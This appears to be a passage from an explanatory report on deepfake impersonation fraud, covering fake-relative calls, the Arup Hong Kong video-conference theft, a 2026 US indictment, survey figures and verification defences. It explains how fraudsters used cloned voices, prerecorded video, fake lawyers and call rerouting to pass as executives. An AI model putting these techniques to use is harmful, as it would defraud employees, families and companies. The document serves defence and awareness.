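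The first reason also counts against her own remedy. Someone too frightened to ask for a password may be too frightened to send a text, and Shooster's family nearly paid even though he had warned them about such scams. Still, the second-channel check is easier because nobody has to remember a word chosen months ago, and an aunt who fears for her nephew may want to reach him anyway. A bank teller can also suggest it to a customer whose family never chose a password. Neither Tobac nor Vannoni cites a trial of the two methods, so they can only be compared by considering how each would work in particular cases.

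The nephew may not answer his aunt's message right away. Tobac guesses that 9.9 times out of ten he is at the gym and will text back that he is fine, which would show that the call was fake. Until he replies, the aunt can't tell whether he is busy or in jail. A password would work better if the caller claims to be the nephew. If he gives the right word, the call is probably genuine, unless somebody has posted the password online. If he can't, he may be an impostor, or he may be the nephew and too shaken to remember it. A password doesn't help if the caller claims to be a lawyer, because the aunt can't ask the nephew for it.

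The aunt can still check the story itself. Anderson advises asking which jail it is and calling back, and looking up the lawyer's office independently. Tobac suggests getting other people to message the nephew as well. If the arrest is real, an hour of phone calls might keep him in jail an hour longer, but the aunt may lose $10,000 if she pays an impostor.

A caller who forbids hanging up is harder to deal with. The man on the phone told DeStefano that if she called anybody, she would never see her daughter again. A password can work on such a call because the parent can stay on the line and demand that the daughter say it. But a real kidnapper and someone only pretending to have her can both refuse to put her back on, so the parent can't tell from a refusal whether the kidnapping is real.

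The parent can still check through a second channel if they can text during the call or have someone else to help, as DeStefano did when another mother phoned 911. A person alone with a single landline has to choose between hanging up and trusting what they hear, so they have the most to gain from a password.

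## Fake executives and the Hong Kong video conference

An employee who doubts a request from the boss usually has more ways to check it than a parent on the phone with a supposed kidnapper. The employee can ask colleagues or call head office, and most payments can wait a day. Executive impersonation means posing as a senior member of an organisation to get a payment, data or access. It works when the employee doesn't make these checks or when the impostor fakes one of them. In the best-known deepfake case, thieves took HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024.

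### How the theft worked

In the middle of that month, a finance employee at the office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*, the message mentioned a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious. The sender then invited him to a group video conference, where he saw and heard people he took to be the finance chief and other staff. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that there were four to six of these people. The "finance chief" spent most of the meeting giving instructions about investments and ended it in a hurry.

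The meeting overcame the employee's doubts. Within about a week he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee realised what had happened after checking with head office. Police received a report on 29 January.

Everyone on the screen except the employee was fake. Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, told reporters that the thieves had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to imitate them. Chan also said that the thieves had recorded the videos in advance and that there was no dialogue with the victim, the news site HKFP reported. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator, is the fullest official account. It adds that the thieves ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their payment instructions by instant message.

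A meeting makes it hard to notice that a recording can't answer questions. When a finance chief gives instructions to a group, a more junior employee expects to listen, and nobody finds it strange if the other participants stay silent. The thieves used video to look convincing and handled the conversation by text.

The public learned in May 2024 that the victim was Arup. A spokesperson confirmed to Prakash that "fake voices and images were used" and said the thieves had not compromised any of the firm's internal systems. Arup declined to confirm the size of the loss, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, so the figure comes from the police, who had made no arrests when they publicised the case in February. Their investigation was still open in June.

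### Tobac on "just jump on a live call"

Tobac discussed the theft, without naming Arup, at the webinar that 1Kosmos (2025) scheduled for 20 August 2025. She said criminals were talking about using deepfakes on video calls to ask for wire transfers, as had happened to "a large multinational" that lost $25 million. Later she used the case to argue against a common piece of advice. "Most people say just jump on a live call" to verify someone, she said, but if the attacker sends the link, the person who appears will be a deepfake.

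The Hong Kong case supports her. The meeting gave the employee more evidence than the original message had, but that evidence came from the people who had sent the message, so the meeting was not a real second-channel check. If he had called the finance chief by video or phone, using the company directory, he would probably have reached the real one. The advice to talk to the person is sound as long as the employee starts the call.

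Tobac also expected that many organisations would not understand the danger until they suffered such an attack. She said companies would decide they needed a technical tool "once a big one hits" the news. When she said this, the Arup theft, a very large loss, had been in the news for a year and a half, apparently without persuading them.

Just before these remarks, Tobac had shown how little material an attacker needs by impersonating the webinar's host, Mike Engle, chief strategy officer of 1Kosmos, with his permission. Using a voice clone she had made from a minute of his podcast audio, she played audio of him asking a service desk for a new password and a reset of the second login check. She then gave a video tool about 45 seconds of a YouTube clip of Engle, and it matched his lips to the cloned speech. This produced a short video of him making the same request, which an attacker could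 play in a Zoom or Teams call. She refused to name the tool because she thought it was too powerful.

Engle said the voice had his tone and pauses and would get past somebody who was "just doing their job". But he knew it was fake, and nobody at a real service desk heard it. The demonstration is good evidence that a convincing clip is easy to make, but it didn't measure how often staff would comply.

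Tobac's video was a scripted deepfake, like the ones in Hong Kong. She said asking for something unexpected can send such a clip "totally off course". Live deepfakes, which can respond, were still harder to make.

### Live deepfakes and the head-turn test

Live tools have improved since then. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a speaker at a conference in April 2026 showed a realistic 30-second deepfake of another presenter, made in four minutes. He also demonstrated a tool that used his phone's camera to turn his full-body movements into another person's in real time. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, repeatedly used face-swapping software to pass live video job interviews under a false identity, according to the programme entry for Tech Show London's *The Deepfake Interview* (2026).

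Interviewers don't know what an applicant looks or sounds like, so Moore had an easier task than someone impersonating a finance chief to the chief's own staff. Both demonstrations also come from people who speak about security for a living. They suggest that by late 2026 a competent attacker can probably hold a live conversation behind a false face, but neither shows how long the disguise would fool a close colleague.

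This matters for the tests Tobac recommended at the webinar, which were to ask the caller to turn their head hard to one side, pass a hand in front of their face or stick out their tongue. Hong Kong police had given similar advice soon after the Arup theft, according to The Decoder's *Multinational reportedly loses HKD 200 million to deepfake fraud*, and the government repeated it that June.

The test would very probably have exposed the fake meeting in Hong Kong, because a prerecorded video can't respond to an unexpected request. With a live deepfake, the test relies on a software flaw that distorts the edge of the false face when the head turns. Perry Carpenter of the training company KnowBe4 said in Global Finance's *Deepfakes Put Corporate Finance At Risk* that newer models were starting to correct such irregularities in real time. He had tested one program that froze the picture on the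 last good frame whenever the fake began to fail, which would look like a bad connection to the person watching.

Carpenter therefore doesn't train clients to look for visual flaws, because he thinks it can give them a false sense of security. Although a face that smears during a head turn is still suspicious, a smooth turn is only weak evidence that the caller is real, and it will get weaker as the software improves. The test also doesn't work on an ordinary phone call, and an employee may not dare to ask the finance chief to stick out their tongue.

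### Was it the AI or the payment procedure?

The deepfake seems to have made a difference at Arup. The employee doubted the message until he joined the meeting, so without the meeting he might well have refused to pay. But he then made 15 payments over several days, averaging about US$1.7 million each, and apparently nobody contacted the finance chief in time to stop them. Public accounts don't specify whether Arup required a second person to approve such payments, but if it did, the approval failed to catch the fraud.

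A larger American case followed a similar pattern. In November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three people accused of taking more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment alleges that they used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice or image in calls with an employee. The impostor asked for help with a confidential deal and told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm, but members of the group also played the lawyers. The alleged victims include a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million, a Florida pet food company that lost $5.2 million, and hospital systems in Missouri and California.

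The fake lawyer helps the fraud by giving a doubtful employee someone else to ask. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that one defendant kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade victims not to discuss the deal with colleagues. Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, argues in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that the fraud worked because companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, and that the fakes did not need to be perfect. The charges remain allegations, and lawyers for one of the three defendants deny them.

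If the charges are accurate, they also suggest that the FBI's figure for AI-related business email compromise is too low. The FBI counted just over $30 million for all of 2025. The alleged $129 million, spread evenly over 20 months, comes to about $77 million a year, so one group may have taken more than twice the FBI's total. Some of the victims were abroad, and the thefts may not have been evenly spread, but the comparison is still a stronger reason to suspect an undercount than the FBI's own general caution about its number.

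Scammers can steal as much without deepfakes. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reported that a chief executive had transferred $36.3 million, more than Arup lost, for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the company's chairman on WhatsApp. The coverage presented it as an ordinary impersonation, not as a deepfake.

Heaton is therefore right about what turns a successful lie into a large loss, but understates the technology's role. Arup's employee had already noticed something wrong, as security training tries to teach people to do, but the fake meeting dispelled his suspicion. A payment rule that did not depend on his judgment could still have stopped the theft.

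Fraudsters targeted another Hong Kong company on 20 May 2024, days after newspapers named Arup. An employee of the multinational trading firm received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a finance chief in Britain. A video conference of nearly 30 minutes followed, and the employee was told to transfer nearly HK$4 million (about US$500,000). Police believe this impostor also played altered footage taken from public videos.

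Scammers tried and failed to defraud the advertising group WPP. They used a public photograph of its chief executive, Mark Read, to open a WhatsApp account, then set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with another executive, who was their target. In the meeting they used a voice clone of one colleague and impersonated Read by typing in the chat window. They wanted money and personal details. WPP would not tell Global Finance how it foiled the scam, so the case can't show which defence works.

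### How often companies meet deepfakes

The most widely quoted survey is by Gartner, a research company that questioned 297 senior cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2026. According to *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* (Hinton, 2026), 41% reported at least one incident in the previous year in which someone used a deepfake on an audio call with an employee, and 36% reported one on a video call. Gartner counted attempts that staff detected as well as attacks that succeeded. Far more, 79%, reported phishing or other fraud by email.

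*Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) covered the same survey, but its title doesn't fit the trend. A year earlier, Gartner surveyed 302 leaders and found 44% for audio and 36% for video, according to IT Pro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate*. A fall of three points could easily be chance in samples of this size. The surveys don't rule out an increase either, since they count a company that received one fake call the same as one that received a hundred, and security chiefs can only report the deepfakes that somebody recognised.

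How common deepfake attacks appear to be depends heavily on how they are defined. Gartner (2025) reported that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack of some kind, including attacks on automated processes. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, described another survey in which three quarters of security leaders had faced a "suspected" incident. Hong Kong police, who count reported crimes, recorded only three deepfake fraud cases from the start of 2023 to the end of May 2024.

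Jessica Barker of Cygenta told Page that attackers use cloned voices more often than deepfake video, which they tend to save for specific, high-value targets. The difference between Gartner's audio and video figures is too small to support this much, but Barker's view makes economic sense. A voice clone is cheaper to make and needs only a phone call, while a fake meeting is worth the extra effort when the target can send millions.

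### Checks that do not depend on recognising anyone

Tobac sells security training, but she told the webinar, "You can't train your way to a hundred percent." That admission goes against her commercial interest, though it suited the webinar's host, 1Kosmos, which sells identity checks. When someone in the audience asked how a business could prevent deepfake attacks, she began by recommending 1Kosmos's product and added, "That's why we're all here today." She wants training combined with fixed procedures for verifying identity and with technical tools, so that one layer catches what another misses.

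The easiest check is to call the requester back on a number the company already has on file. The Arup employee discovered the theft by contacting head office, and the same call a week earlier would probably have prevented it. Call-backs can fail if the attacker controls the line. Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT, told Global Finance about a bank that became suspicious of a cheque and phoned the company that had supposedly written it. The fraudster had already told the phone company to reroute that company's calls to him, so he answered and confirmed the cheque. Madnick recommends having the phone company agree never to reroute calls without checking first. A company can also confirm large payments through two separate contacts.

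A code can also confirm the executive's identity during a call. The employee sends a number to the phone or account that the company has on file for the executive, and the caller has to read it back. An impostor who has only a copied face and voice won't have the number. A code sent to a "new phone" that the caller has just mentioned proves nothing. The method also fails if an attacker has already persuaded the help desk to move the executive's login checks to another device, as Scattered Spider does. Madnick suggests a new code word each day or even for each transaction, which is harder to steal in advance than a permanent one but takes more work to distribute.

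A second approver protects the company when the first employee is convinced by the fake. This works best if the approver did not attend the meeting and contacts the executive separately. Otherwise the thieves can invite both employees to the same fake conference, or the approver may trust the colleague who attended. Demands for secrecy, as at Arup and in the alleged "Lawyer Call" script, discourage the employee from involving anyone else. A firm rule that nobody can release a large payment alone, however confidential it is, lets the employee refuse without accusing the boss of being fake.

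Personal questions seem weaker than any of these, since Tobac got the answers from a podcast host's childhood friend. Engle said some companies accept the amount of an employee's last pay deposit as proof of identity. Madnick has had more success with a trick question, asking a supposed colleague what their "brother Ben" thinks when there is no such brother. He doesn't expect this to keep working, since an AI system can learn who someone's siblings are.

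Technical identity checks require something an impostor should find harder to obtain. Engle's company has callers scan a code on the screen with an identity app, which confirms who they are separately from the call. "I don't care what the video looks like," he said. Other systems compare a live selfie with an identity document. Tobac thought 1Kosmos's mobile check had stopped her deepfake because such systems can often detect a screen in front of the camera or software feeding in a false picture. She also said she gets past some other companies' systems. Moore demonstrated attacks on facial recognition at a 2026 security conference, and Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026) concluded that products need defences against both tricks. Buyers should therefore want results from independent testers, not just a failed attack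 at the seller's own event.

Few companies seem to have bought such tools. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* that only 10% of security teams had defences built for deepfakes, a figure from Pindrop, which sells them. Staff also have to carry, update and remember to use an identity app or a physical key. Engle admitted that he has seven such keys for different banking applications and doesn't carry them all. Teams without such defences aren't necessarily helpless, and a finance department that makes only a few very large transfers a week could sensibly start with a phone call to a number on file and a second signature.
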